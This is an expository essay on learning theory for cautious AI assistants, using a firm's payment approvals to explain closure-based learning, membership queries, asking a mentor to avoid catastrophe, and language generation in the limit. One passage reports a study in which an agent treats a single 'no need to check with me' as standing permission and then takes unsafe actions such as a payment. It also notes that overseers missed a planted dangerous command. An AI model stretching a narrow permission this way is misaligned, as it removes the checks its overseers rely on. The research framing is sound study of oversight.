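Valiant's method for lists of requirements needs no questions, but the one for lists of reasons does. Suppose the firm permits a payment if at least one of several reasons applies, and each reason is a combination of facts, such as "purchase order and delivery note". The assistant sees an approved payment with a purchase order and a delivery note, made to a known supplier on a Tuesday. It then asks about the same payment with one fact removed at a time:

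- Without the purchase order? No.
- Without the delivery note? No.
- To an unknown supplier? Yes, so the assistant drops this fact.
- On another day? Yes, so it drops this one too.

The two remaining facts are one of the firm's reasons. The assistant repeats the process whenever it sees an approved payment that none of the reasons it has found explains. With 20 facts and five reasons, Valiant's bounds are 320 approvals and 100 questions for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. Hanneke's lower bound implies that a safe assistant that couldn't ask might need about 77,500 approvals.

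### Three answers that cover a whole record

Rules bounded by a straight line can't be learned from approvals alone, but Hanneke and colleagues show that they can be learned with questions. Suppose again that the firm permits a payment when the amount plus $10 per day of age is at most $600. The assistant knows only that a straight line separates permitted payments from forbidden ones. It has four approvals, for $250 and $450 after 8 days and for the same amounts after 12 days.

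The assistant draws the convex hull of the approved payments, here a rectangle. At each corner, it extends the two edges that meet there to form a wedge, then closes the wedge with a third line to make a triangle that contains every approved payment. One corner of the triangle is already an approved payment, so the assistant only needs to ask about the other two.

| Triangle starts at | Other corners | Answers |
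|---|---|---|
| $250 after 8 days | $650 after 8 days, $250 after 16 days | No, yes |
| $250 after 12 days | $650 after 12 days, $250 after 4 days | No, yes |
| $450 after 8 days | $50 after 8 days, $450 after 16 days | Yes, no |
| $450 after 12 days | $50 after 12 days, $450 after 4 days | Yes, yes |

The firm permits all three corners of the last triangle. If the corners are all on the permitted side of a straight line, everything inside the triangle is too. The assistant can now pay $400 after 6 days, which lies outside the rectangle.

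One of the triangles always passes. If we slide the firm's line towards the approved payments, it first touches one of them, here $450 after 12 days. Both edges that meet at this corner lead away from the line, so the whole wedge between them is permitted.

The triangle also solves the problem of payments on a circle, where a polygon drawn around the record may exclude most new payments. A triangle is too simple to fit the record that closely, so if it contains several hundred random approvals, it will probably contain most future ones too.

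With d features, the triangle becomes a shape with d + 1 corners. There are far too many candidate shapes to ask about each, but an answer about one corner often settles others. The full method needs at most about

(d² log d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε examples and d³ log³ d · log(1/(εδ)) questions,

up to constant factors. Cutting the acceptable share of refusals from 5% to 0.05% multiplies the number of examples by more than 100, but the number of questions by only about 1.6 if δ is 1%. More features are expensive, since going from 2 to 20 multiplies the bound on questions by about 80,000. Much of this may be avoidable, because the best known lower bound is only of order d examples or questions. The method can also take a very long time to compute, and nobody has found a fast one.

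Questions can't replace the examples here. Hanneke and colleagues cite an earlier result that a learner with membership queries alone can learn only finite classes, and there are infinitely many lines.

### When a short series of questions is enough

In the payment example, every rule that fits the three "yes" answers also permits all the recorded payments. Hanneke and colleagues call a series of questions that always achieves this an adaptive-query compression scheme, in which each question may depend on the earlier answers. The series must rule out every candidate rule that forbids something on record, but it doesn't have to identify the firm's rule.

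They prove that a class of rules over d yes-or-no facts is learnable in Valiant's model exactly when every possible record has such a series whose length grows no faster than a power of d.

A short series of questions is enough. Suppose the assistant allows only payments permitted by every rule consistent with the answers. This is as safe as the closure, and it allows everything on record. It will probably also allow most new permitted payments, because a few answers can produce only a limited number of different sets of allowed payments. With 20 facts and 10 questions, there are at most about 2²¹⁰ such sets. Any given set that misses more than 5% of permitted payments has a chance below 0.95ᵐ of containing all m approvals. With about 2,900 approvals, the chance that any set missing that much contains them all is below 1%.

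To prove the other direction, Hanneke and colleagues start with a learner that works. They run it on random draws from the record and turn each draw into a question. The answers settle a fixed share of the record, which the researchers set aside before repeating the process on the rest. This takes at most about d rounds.

This characterization covers any finite collection of acts. For infinite collections, such as payments with continuous amounts, no one yet knows exactly which classes can be learned with questions.

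### One bad account in a million

Asking doesn't help much if the firm will pay any account except perhaps one. Almost every question gets a "yes", which clears only the account asked about. After 1,000 approvals and 1,000 questions about other accounts, the assistant can safely pay only 0.2% of a million accounts. Hanneke and colleagues prove that this class of rules can't be learned even with questions.

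The same problem affects risk scores, where each of 20 facts carries an unknown number of points. Any combination of facts might be the only forbidden one, so the assistant may have to ask about all 1,048,576 combinations. The rule is a flat boundary, as in the triangle method, but that method can't be used here because it needs to ask about points between and beyond the possible payments, and no employee can say whether the firm would permit a payment that is 30% urgent.

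Other kinds of question would help. If an employee knows who the fraudster is, the assistant can ask for the name. If the firm knows its scoring system, the assistant can ask how many points each fact carries. Valiant also studied stronger questions, such as whether a fact ever matters in combination with certain others, and remarked that the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable questions "does not appear sharp". Membership queries suit an overseer who can judge a case but can't state the rule.

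### Asking only when the rules disagree

An assistant at work can wait for a request and ask only if the remaining candidate rules disagree about it, so it doesn't need to design questions in advance. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, based the KWIK model on this idea. An adversary chooses the cases. For each one, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", in which case it learns the true answer. It may fail only with a small probability, and there must be a limit on how many times it says "I don't know".

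If the class H contains finitely many rules, the learner can answer when all remaining rules agree and otherwise say "I don't know". Seeing the correct answer after each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so the learner says it at most |H| − 1 times, where |H| is the number of rules. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a bar has one customer who starts fights and another who prevents them. With 20 customers, there are 380 possibilities for who these two are, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 379 times. Learning the outcome for each possible group of customers separately could require saying it about a million times.

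The standard model assumes that the true rule is in the class. If it isn't, the limit on how many times the learner says "I don't know" should still hold, but its other answers can be wrong. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) relaxes this assumption.

For some simple rules, an assistant that must be certain before it refuses, as well as before it permits, may have to ask very many questions. Suppose a payment is allowed only if every fact on an unknown list is true, and the list is drawn from n facts. An assistant that refuses when unsure, and is told about each wrong refusal, learns the list after at most n + 1 mistakes and never wrongly allows a payment. Li and colleagues report that a KWIK learner, which must say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, may have to do so on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 facts, that is at most 41 wrong refusals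 compared with about a million questions.

If the assistant asks about every payment outside the box around approved payments, the extra questions come from permitted payments that fall outside it. The first 10,000 permitted payments lead to at most about 35 of these questions on average, because new ones fall outside the box less and less often.

Forbidden requests can lead to far more questions. Suppose a supplier asks for $460 after 40 days, then $470 after 39 days, then $480 after 38. The firm refuses each request because the invoice is more than 30 days old, but the assistant doesn't know the reason. A rule that forbids $460 after 40 days may still permit $470 after 39, so the assistant has to ask again each time. The firm could limit the number of questions and have the assistant refuse anything doubtful after that. This would block some permitted payments but would be no less safe.

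*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies learners that must never be wrong but may decline to answer. These learners train on examples of both permitted and forbidden acts. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that such a learner answers the largest possible share of cases by declining exactly when the rules that fit its examples disagree. If the set of possible rules is finite, the share of cases declined falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. If the rules separate permitted from forbidden acts with a straight line, the learner may have to decline every case under the worst distribution of cases, even though it has seen examples of forbidden acts.

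El-Yaniv and Wiener can guarantee useful coverage for these rules if the cases form a finite number of bell-shaped clusters. Their *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (2012) shows that a learner requesting labels only for the cases it would decline can need exponentially fewer labels when the share of such cases falls quickly.

### When one mistake can't be undone

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied agents that can't recover from a catastrophe. In each situation, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what the mentor would do. The agent never learns how risky its own choices were.

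They first prove that, in general, an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Suppose it makes a million decisions, each between two actions, and may ask 1,000 questions. The situations fall into 10,000 groups, and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help in the others. The questions can cover at most 1,000 groups, so the agent has to guess in at least 9,000. A wrong guess has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 1 in 40,000 chance on average. Even so, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of making all million decisions without a catastrophe, while a perfect mentor would make them all safely.

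The agent can do much better if the mentor's way of acting comes from a class that is learnable without catastrophes, and if advice carries over between similar situations. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in situation x, and π(x) the mentor's action there. The second assumption is that, for some constant L,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

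The agent learns to predict the mentor's action. Before it acts, it checks whether it has seen the mentor take the same action in a similar situation, and if not, it asks the mentor. Its predictions are rarely wrong, and when they are, the similarity between the two situations keeps the added risk low. Over longer runs, the agent uses a stricter standard of similarity, so the total risk it adds to the mentor's approaches zero. The share of decisions it asks about also approaches zero.

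*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also achieve a goal, and proves that their average reward approaches the mentor's. With n features, an agent asks at most on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions over T decisions. The table ignores constant factors.

| Features | Share of a million decisions it may ask about | Decisions before the share falls to 1% |
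|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The agent eventually becomes self-sufficient, but with ten features the bound alone doesn't guarantee that this happens within a realistic time. Real agents may need far fewer questions than this worst case.

These agents are only as safe as their mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe. The mentor doesn't have to be very capable, though. In delegative reinforcement learning, described in a comment on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, the agent hands a decision to an adviser when it isn't sure an action is safe. If the adviser never makes an irreversible mistake and has some small chance of choosing the best action, the agent eventually performs almost optimally. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a related guarantee for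 an agent that returns control to a mentor when its own plans look risky. While the agent is pursuing its own plans, it won't trigger any event with a short description until a mentor has triggered that event.

### What the overseer has to judge

Yudkowsky's conservative planner asks for help in a similar way, by flagging unusual steps for a person to approve. The version space lets us define an unusual step exactly, as one that some remaining rule forbids. Flagging can also recover much of what is lost through caution. For the supplier's $450 bulk offer, asking one question saves the firm $270.

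But the person has to be able to judge the flagged step. An employee can look up whether the firm accepts bulk offers, but a cook can't tell whether a burrito assembled atom by atom is safe to eat. The most informative questions are often the hardest to answer, because they fall near the boundary of the rule. Lang and Baum found this in 1992 when they tried to teach a program to read handwritten digits. The program asked people about blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7, which people couldn't identify reliably.

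A single wrong answer can make the assistant learn the wrong rule. In the search for the $500 limit, if the employee mistakenly says yes to $5,225 and answers the other 19 questions correctly, the assistant concludes that the limit is $5,225. If the employee gets 1% of answers wrong, there is an 18% chance of at least one error in 20 questions. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces this chance to about 0.6%, provided the errors are independent. Repeating the questions doesn't help if the employee misunderstands the rule.

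A wrong "no" can also be dangerous. If the employee wrongly says that only supplier A is forbidden, the assistant may pay the fraudster, just as it might if a bookkeeper overlooked something.

Overseers may answer more carelessly when an agent asks often, and even Anthropic's paid testers usually missed the planted dangerous command. Overseers may also tell the agent to stop asking. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user lets an AI agent delete some test results and adds, "no need to check with me". The agent saves a note that the user doesn't want it to ask for confirmation before acting.

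The paper uses six riskier tasks, including a payment, to illustrate the effect of notes saved after minor chores. In ten attempts at each task, the agent never took the unsafe action without memory but took it every time with a saved note. It had treated one permission to skip a question as a general rule, although a cautious reading would have limited that permission to the deletion at hand.

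## Is it easier to produce permitted acts than to learn the whole rule?

An overseer's answers help an assistant find the boundary of the permitted set, but an assistant that chooses its own acts may not need to find it. In the example of the firm that will pay any of a million accounts except perhaps a fraudster's, an assistant that judges incoming requests may do no better than guess. An assistant that instead chooses which accounts to pay, and never pays the same account twice, will pay the fraudster at most once.

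Since 2024, learning theorists have studied this easier task under the name "language generation". A language here is any set of strings (sequences of symbols), and it represents the permitted set.

### Gold's theorem

In E. Mark Gold's 1967 model, the learner has to find the whole rule. It sees permitted acts one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every permitted act eventually appears. After each one, it guesses a rule. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always makes the same correct guess, even though it can't tell when it has reached that point.

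Suppose a firm numbers its suppliers 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and its rule permits payments to some finite list of them. An assistant can learn this rule by always guessing that the list consists of the suppliers it has seen paid so far. But if the rule might instead permit payments to every supplier, no learner can succeed on all the possible rules from positive examples alone. Gold proved this for any class that contains every finite set and at least one infinite one, as Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) recount in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*.

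To see why, suppose an opponent chooses the order of the examples. The opponent shows supplier 1 repeatedly until the assistant guesses "only supplier 1". The assistant must eventually guess this if it is to learn the rule, because that may be the rule. The opponent then adds supplier 2 and repeats both until the assistant guesses "only 1 and 2", then adds supplier 3, and so on. If the assistant ever fails to make the expected guess, the opponent adds no more suppliers, and the assistant has failed to learn a finite list. If it always makes the expected guess, every supplier eventually appears. The true rule is then "pay every supplier", but the assistant keeps returning to finite lists.

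### Angluin's tell-tales

In 1980, Dana Angluin found what a class needs to escape this trap. Each rule L must have a tell-tale, which is a finite set T of acts that L permits, such that

no candidate rule that permits all of T is strictly narrower than L.

If every candidate has the form "suppliers numbered k or higher", each rule's tell-tale is just supplier k. Any candidate that permits supplier k starts at k or lower, so it isn't narrower. In Gold's class, "pay every supplier" has no tell-tale, because any finite set T is itself a narrower candidate list.

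Tell-tales are necessary because a learner that succeeds on L must at some point settle on L and keep it, whatever further acts from L it sees. If a narrower rule also permitted every act it had seen by then, the learner would stay with L even when the narrower rule was the true one.

A learner that can list the tell-tales can also succeed. It guesses the first candidate that permits every act in the record and whose tell-tale, as listed so far, also appears there. Its final guess permits every example, so it contains the true rule. The true rule also contains the guess's tell-tale, so it can't be narrower than the guess, and the two must be the same.

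Lange and Zeugmann also studied computer programs that change their guess only when an example contradicts it. Such a program can succeed only if it never guesses a rule broader than the true one, since no permitted act would correct the mistake. They constructed a class of rules that these programs cannot learn, although another program can learn it in Gold's sense. For some classes, a program has to guess too broadly at times before it learns the whole rule.

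### Producing something new instead

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's setting but changed the task. After each example, the learner only has to produce one permitted act that it hasn't seen. It gets no feedback on whether its own acts were permitted, and it succeeds if it makes no mistakes from some point on. They proved that a learner can do this for every countable collection of rules, meaning one that can be put in a numbered list, as long as each rule permits infinitely many acts.

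In some collections, the learner can produce permitted acts using only the closure of the examples. Suppose the permitted numbers are evenly spaced integers, either starting from some number or continuing forever in both directions. After seeing 7 and 10, the learner knows that 13, 16, 19 and so on are permitted, because the true spacing must divide 3. It can keep producing permitted numbers forever without a mistake. But no learner can identify the rule in this class, because an opponent can keep the learner uncertain about whether the sequence has a first number.

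The closure doesn't help if the firm will pay every supplier except those on an unknown finite list. Any supplier not on record might be on that list, so the closure contains only the suppliers already on record. The assistant can still pay the supplier numbered one above the highest on record. Eventually the record includes a supplier numbered higher than everyone on the list, and from then on the assistant makes no mistakes.

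### Six payments from a list of rules

A general method has to work for any list of candidate rules. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that the obvious approach, using each rule in turn until an example contradicts it, never reaches the true rule if one that is too broad comes before it.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan solve this by looking for critical rules. A rule is critical if it fits the record and every act it permits is also permitted by each earlier rule on the list that fits. After t examples, the learner considers the first t rules and produces an act that the last critical one permits.

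Suppose the firm permits only multiples of $10. The assistant's list begins with "any whole amount", followed by multiples of $5, $10, $4, $20 and $7. Each time, the assistant pays the smallest amount that its current rule permits and that isn't on record.

| Newly approved | Rule added to the search | Last critical rule | Assistant pays | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Any whole amount | Any whole amount | $1 | No |
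| $20 | Multiples of $5 | Multiples of $5 | $5 | No |
| $40 | Multiples of $10 | Multiples of $10 | $10 | Yes |
| $100 | Multiples of $4 | Multiples of $10 | $10 | Yes |
| $140 | Multiples of $20 | Multiples of $20 | $80 | Yes |
| $30 | Multiples of $7 | Multiples of $10 | $10 | Yes |

After the fourth approval, "multiples of $4" fits the record but isn't critical, because it allows amounts that "multiples of $10" doesn't. Without the requirement that a rule be critical, the assistant would have paid $4. After the fifth approval, the assistant uses a narrower rule than the firm's, which does no harm.

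The method works because the true rule eventually becomes critical and stays so. Any earlier rule that doesn't contain the true one forbids some permitted act, and that act eventually appears as an example, which eliminates the rule. After that, every earlier rule that still fits contains the true one. The critical rules form a chain, each inside the one before, and *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that the learner can safely use any rule after the true one in the chain.

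A computer can't compare two infinite rules in full, so the practical version compares them on a finite number of acts. If a longer comparison shows that a rule isn't critical after all, the program goes back to an earlier rule.

An assistant usually can't choose any act it likes, because someone gives it a task. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to a learner that receives the beginning of a string and has to complete it. Their proof requires every candidate rule to permit infinitely many completions of every beginning. The task of paying one particular invoice doesn't meet this condition if some candidate rules forbid paying that supplier at all.

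### Why "eventually" gives no date

The assistant in the table stops making mistakes after two payments, but it has no way of knowing this. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) shows that when the firm excludes an unknown finite list of suppliers, a guarantee that mistakes will eventually stop puts no limit on how many come first. An opponent can choose examples that avoid every supplier the assistant pays. After a thousand payments, the excluded list could consist of exactly the suppliers it has paid, so all thousand payments may have been forbidden. The same argument works for any finite number of payments.

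If there are only finitely many candidate rules, the assistant can work out in advance how many different examples will be enough for it to keep producing new permitted acts. Let m\* be the largest number of acts shared by any group of candidates with only finitely many acts in common. After m\* + 1 different examples, the remaining candidates must have infinitely many acts in common, so the closure never runs out. For example, if the firm has one of two policies that share exactly 500 suppliers, 501 different examples are enough to rule one out.

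No number of examples is always enough to learn the whole rule. Suppose the firm pays either every supplier or only the even-numbered ones. The assistant can safely pay even-numbered suppliers from the start. But if all the examples it has seen are even-numbered, it can't know which policy the firm follows, however many there are.

An assistant that must pay somebody at every step may have to guess before it has seen m\* + 1 examples. If it can also wait, it makes no mistakes, because it can limit its payments to suppliers in the closure.

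### Validity against breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner may use narrower and narrower parts of the permitted set over time. They compare its early mistakes to hallucination, when a language model produces plausible but invalid text, and its later narrowness to mode collapse, when a model produces only a small range of outputs. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) notes that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a learner must give up breadth to achieve validity.

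Requiring breadth can make the task impossible if breadth means covering every permitted act. Suppose the firm will pay every supplier except perhaps one, and the assistant must eventually be willing to pay exactly those new suppliers that are permitted. An opponent shows the suppliers one by one but leaves out supplier 1. Eventually the assistant must stop being willing to pay supplier 1, who may be the exception. The opponent then shows supplier 1 and leaves out another supplier who hasn't appeared yet. If this goes on forever, the firm permits everyone, but the assistant has repeatedly refused a permitted supplier.

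This is Gold's argument in a new form. An assistant that only has to find someone to pay avoids the problem, because it never has to decide about the missing supplier.

In a second paper, *Language Generation in the Limit*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) summarize what others have proved about breadth. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that learners can't in general achieve full breadth, even from random examples. Kleinberg and Wei found that a learner can still produce a subset with positive density, meaning that its share of the permitted set doesn't shrink to zero.

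### More examples than anyone can compute

For a finite list of rules, m\* + 1 is always finite, but Arenas and colleagues show that it can be impossible to calculate. They study context-free grammars, which programmers use to define the syntax of programming languages. Even with two candidate grammars, no algorithm can always calculate a sufficient number of examples.

The proof builds two grammars from any computer program that takes no input. If the program halts after t steps, the grammars have exactly 2ᵗ strings in common, so any sufficient number of examples, m, must be larger than 2ᵗ. Anyone who could calculate m could therefore run the program until 2ᵗ reached m. If it hadn't halted by then, it never would. That would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

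Regular expressions, the patterns that software often uses to match file names and commands, do have a computable bound on the number of examples needed. For three candidate patterns over two letters, each at most nine symbols long, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. This is a worst-case figure, but Arenas and colleagues prove that the number needed can grow doubly exponentially as the list of candidates gets longer. They also find exponential growth for a class of patterns that Gold's learner can identify, so a few examples may not be enough even when a learner can eventually find the rule.

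### Counting mistakes instead of waiting for the last one

A firm may care more about how many mistakes its assistant makes than about when the last one comes. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, show that the last mistake can come late even when there are few in total. For example, if two possible policies have 500 suppliers in common, the assistant can pay those first. Once the record contains all 500, it has to guess, and it may guess wrong. The next example then reveals the true policy, so the assistant makes no further mistakes.

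With N candidate rules, they limit the number of mistakes to log₂ N. Each rule starts with a weight of 1. The assistant adds up the weights of the rules that permit each new act, and chooses the act with the highest total. It then looks at the next approved act and updates the weights:

- A rule that forbids the approved act gets a weight of zero.
- A rule that permits the approved act but forbids the assistant's choice has its weight doubled.

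The total weight never rises. The rules that permit the assistant's choice weighed at least as much as the rules that permit the approved act. This remains true when we leave out the rules that permit both. So when the rules that permit only the approved act gain weight, they add no more than is lost when the rules that permit only the assistant's choice drop out. The true rule never drops out, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After k mistakes its weight is 2ᵏ, which can't exceed the total of N.

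With a million candidate rules, the assistant therefore makes at most 19 mistakes. For finite lists of rules, the same method also stops making mistakes as early as any method can guarantee. Hanneke's lower bound implies that a learner that must never permit a forbidden payment may need about five million approvals to reach 95% coverage when it is learning which of a million suppliers, if any, the firm forbids.

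When the true rule is the i-th on an infinite list, the number of mistakes grows only like log i. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that any learner that meets an earlier guarantee on when mistakes stop may make a number of mistakes proportional to i.

Li and colleagues require only that the share of mistakes shrink to zero, at a rate that holds whichever candidate rule is true. Suppose suppliers come in groups of one, two, three and so on, with at most one fraudster in each. No assistant can guarantee that its mistakes will ever stop, because it eventually uses up any group and may meet another fraudster in the next. But an assistant that knows it will make 1,000 payments can choose a group of several thousand suppliers, pay each at most once, and make at most one mistake. Even without knowing how many payments it will make, it can drive the share of mistakes towards zero.

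### When approved items turn out to be harmful

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) considers a set K of valid items and a set H of harmful ones, which may overlap. The learner sees examples from both sets, each labeled with the set it comes from, and every member of either set eventually appears. The learner must produce new items that are in K but not in H. If K contains only finitely many safe items, or none, the learner must eventually report that it has no new safe items to produce.

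Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that identifying the safe set is impossible in general, even with the harmful examples, which Gold's problem doesn't include. In their construction, K is all the integers. H contains zero and the positive even numbers, and it may also contain either all the negative numbers or only those down to some unknown point.

An opponent starts by showing no harmful negative numbers. Once the learner guesses that all negative numbers are safe, the opponent reveals that −1 is harmful. Once it guesses that −2 and everything below are safe, the opponent reveals that −2 is harmful, and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the expected guess, the opponent reveals no more harmful negative numbers, and the learner never finds the safe set. Otherwise all negative numbers turn out to be harmful, and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

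Producing safe numbers is easy in this example because the positive odd numbers are safe in every case. But Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that safe generation in general is at least as hard as finding the whole rule in Gold's model. If a program could solve every safe-generation problem, a learner could use it to compare candidate rules two at a time. In the long run, only the true rule and broader ones fit the record. The program would keep producing items for some pairs and report that nothing is left for others, and the learner could use this difference to identify the true rule. No learner can identify the true rule for every class of rules, so no program can solve every safe-generation problem.

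The task is difficult partly because the examples of K may themselves be harmful. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method discards any rule that contradicts the record. Here it might discard the true safe set because the record contains a valid but harmful item that nobody has yet labelled as harmful. A payments record has the same flaw if the firm later discovers fraud in payments it approved. If the learner knew that every example of K was safe, and infinitely many safe items existed, the original method would still work.

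The proof also depends on requiring the learner to recognize when it has run out of safe items, so it doesn't show that safe generation is this hard when plenty of safe items are known to exist.

### One recorded answer per situation

A real assistant learns from a fixed record of examples. Each example usually shows one act that was right in one situation, though other acts may have been right too, just as a proof shows one way to prove a theorem. Supervised fine-tuning uses data of this kind. If the situation never changed, the assistant could repeat an approved act, but it has to handle new situations.

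Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, ask how many such examples a learner needs to give one correct answer in most new situations. They assume that the rule for which answers are correct comes from a known finite class R. The demonstrator always answers correctly but may choose among the correct answers in any way. The number of examples needed is of order

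(log |R| + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where ε is the acceptable share of wrong answers and δ the acceptable chance of failure. The number of correct answers per situation makes no difference, and squaring the number of candidate rules only doubles log |R|.

Their method is the source of the weights described above, which Kleinberg and colleagues adapted. In each recorded situation, the learner chooses the answer with the most total weight, then looks at the demonstrator's answer and updates the weights. With 1,000 candidate rules, it makes at most 9 mistakes on the whole record. If it stops at a random point in a record of 200 examples, its expected error rate in new situations is at most 9 in 200, or 4.5%.

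These wrong answers are false permissions, so the guarantee is weaker than the closure's. It also holds only on average, so it offers little protection if the assistant searches hard for high-scoring acts. An assistant that is allowed to decline or ask can avoid wrong answers by staying within the closure.

### When the most likely model is wrong

Developers usually fit a model to demonstrations by maximizing likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes the recorded answers most probable. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can fail even with a small class of rules.

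Suppose one candidate rule permits only bank transfers, and the other permits transfers and cheques. The record shows transfers to 1,000 suppliers. One model pays everyone by transfer. Another pays those 1,000 suppliers by transfer and all others by cheque, which the second rule allows. Both models give the record a probability of 1, so maximizing likelihood could select either. The assistant may therefore send a cheque to every new supplier, even if the firm forbids cheques. The weighted learner pays everyone by transfer, because both rules permit transfers.

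A real network probably wouldn't memorize 1,000 suppliers and treat the rest differently, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out. Maximizing likelihood does work if the demonstrator's habits come from a small enough class. But Joshi and colleagues argue that this is a stronger assumption, because it requires modeling how particular students write their solutions, not just what makes a solution correct.

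If the demonstrator makes mistakes, the learner can only aim to do about as well as the demonstrator, and it may need on the order of 1/ε² examples. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) shows that this number falls to 1/ε if the learner can give two or more answers and only the best one counts.

Suppose a clerk chooses the right one of two payment methods 52% of the time. To do almost as well as the clerk with a single answer, the assistant needs more than a thousand examples to be reasonably sure which method the clerk slightly prefers. If it can propose both methods, it needs no examples, but somebody then has to choose between them. Proposing both therefore helps an assistant that drafts payments for approval but not one that makes payments itself.

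### A clerk who never uses bank transfers

Joshi and colleagues' bound applies only to finite classes of rules. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues extended the theory to infinite classes in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (November 2026), assuming that at most ℓ acts are right in any situation. One of their examples, adapted here to payments, shows how the choice of demonstrations can hide an act that is always right.

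A firm can pay each supplier by bank transfer, card or cheque, and exactly two of these are right. The assistant knows that one of two policies applies:

- **Transfers allowed:** A transfer is right for every supplier. A card is also right for some suppliers and a cheque for the others, in a pattern that could be anything.
- **Transfers forbidden:** A card and a cheque are both right for every supplier.

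If the record listed both right methods for even one supplier, the assistant would know which policy applies. It could then use transfers for everyone under the first policy and cards for everyone under the second.

Now suppose the record shows only the method a clerk used, and the clerk never uses transfers. The assistant sees cards for some suppliers and cheques for others. The clerk had no other choice if transfers are allowed, but could have chosen the same mixture freely if they are forbidden, so the assistant cannot distinguish the two policies from any number of examples.

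Let q be the probability that the assistant uses a transfer to pay a supplier not on record. The assistant is wrong with probability q if transfers are forbidden, and with probability (1 − q)/2 if they are allowed and the pattern of cards and cheques is random. Whatever q is, at least one of these probabilities is ⅓ or more. With enough new suppliers, the assistant may therefore get about a third of payments wrong, however long its record is.

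The assistant could solve the problem by asking one question, whether it may pay a particular supplier by transfer. If the answer is yes, it can use transfers for everyone. If the answer is no, it can use cards for everyone.

### Intersections of a few rules

Hanneke and colleagues prove that, if there are finitely many possible acts, a class of rules is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the intersections of at most ℓ + 1 of its rules are learnable from complete lists of the right acts. An act that several rules permit is a valid demonstration under each of them. If the demonstrator shows only such acts, the learner can't tell which of the rules is true, so it has to do well under all of them, which means learning their intersection.

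In the payment example, a policy that allows transfers and the one that forbids them have only one right method in common for each supplier, either card or cheque. Which suppliers get which method could follow any pattern, so no learner can predict the method for new suppliers.

Learning the whole rule depends on intersections of any finite number of rules, but here ℓ + 1 are enough. To see why, suppose that some sets, each with at most ℓ acts, have no act in common. Take one of these sets, and for each of its acts, pick another set that doesn't contain it. These sets, at most ℓ + 1 in total, have no act in common.

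Learning from demonstrations can also require far more examples than learning from complete lists. The number needed grows like 1/ε with complete lists, up to logarithmic factors, but can grow like 1/ε^ℓ with demonstrations. Hanneke and colleagues construct classes for which no learner can avoid this faster growth. The table leaves out constants and the richness of the class.

| Most right acts in any situation (ℓ) | 1/ε^ℓ for a 5% error | Halving the error multiplies this by |
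|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 400 | 4 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 8 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 32 |

This doesn't contradict the much smaller bound of Joshi and colleagues, because only an infinite class can keep needing this many examples as ε shrinks. The bound with ℓ in the exponent is useless for mathematical proofs, where a theorem may have millions of correct write-ups. Hanneke and colleagues prove that if the number of right acts is unlimited, no measure that depends only on finite parts of a class, as the VC dimension does, can determine which classes are learnable.

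## When does the guarantee fail?

The closure never permits a forbidden act as long as every recorded approval was correct, the firm's rule is among the candidates, and the assistant's description of each act includes whatever makes it acceptable or not. If any of these conditions fails, the assistant can start making forbidden payments without anything in its record looking unusual.

### One wrong approval of $5,000

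The box around the five small payments in the earlier example runs from $20 to $80 and from 3 to 21 days. If an employee then approves a fake invoice for $5,000 after 12 days, the smallest box around all six payments extends to $5,000. The firm's limit is $500, so about 90% of that box is forbidden. Later approvals can't correct this, because adding examples never shrinks the box.

The firm can guard against one wrong entry by having the assistant allow a payment only if it stays in the closure no matter which single entry is deleted. If at most one entry is wrong, at least one of these deletions leaves only correct entries, whose closure is safe, and every allowed payment lies inside that closure. For boxes, the limits become the second-lowest and second-highest amounts and ages, which are $35 to $80 and 5 to 14 days here. This box is safe, but it excludes two of the five genuine payments.

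With longer records, guarding against wrong entries leads to fewer refusals of permitted payments. To guard against k wrong entries, the assistant ignores the k most extreme values on each side. With two features and m genuine approvals, the probability that it refuses the next permitted payment is at most 4(k + 1)/(m + 1). For 480 genuine approvals, this bound is 0.8% with no protection, 1.7% with protection against one wrong entry and 9% with protection against ten. If a fixed 2% of all entries may be wrong, k grows with the record, and the bound never falls below about 8%.

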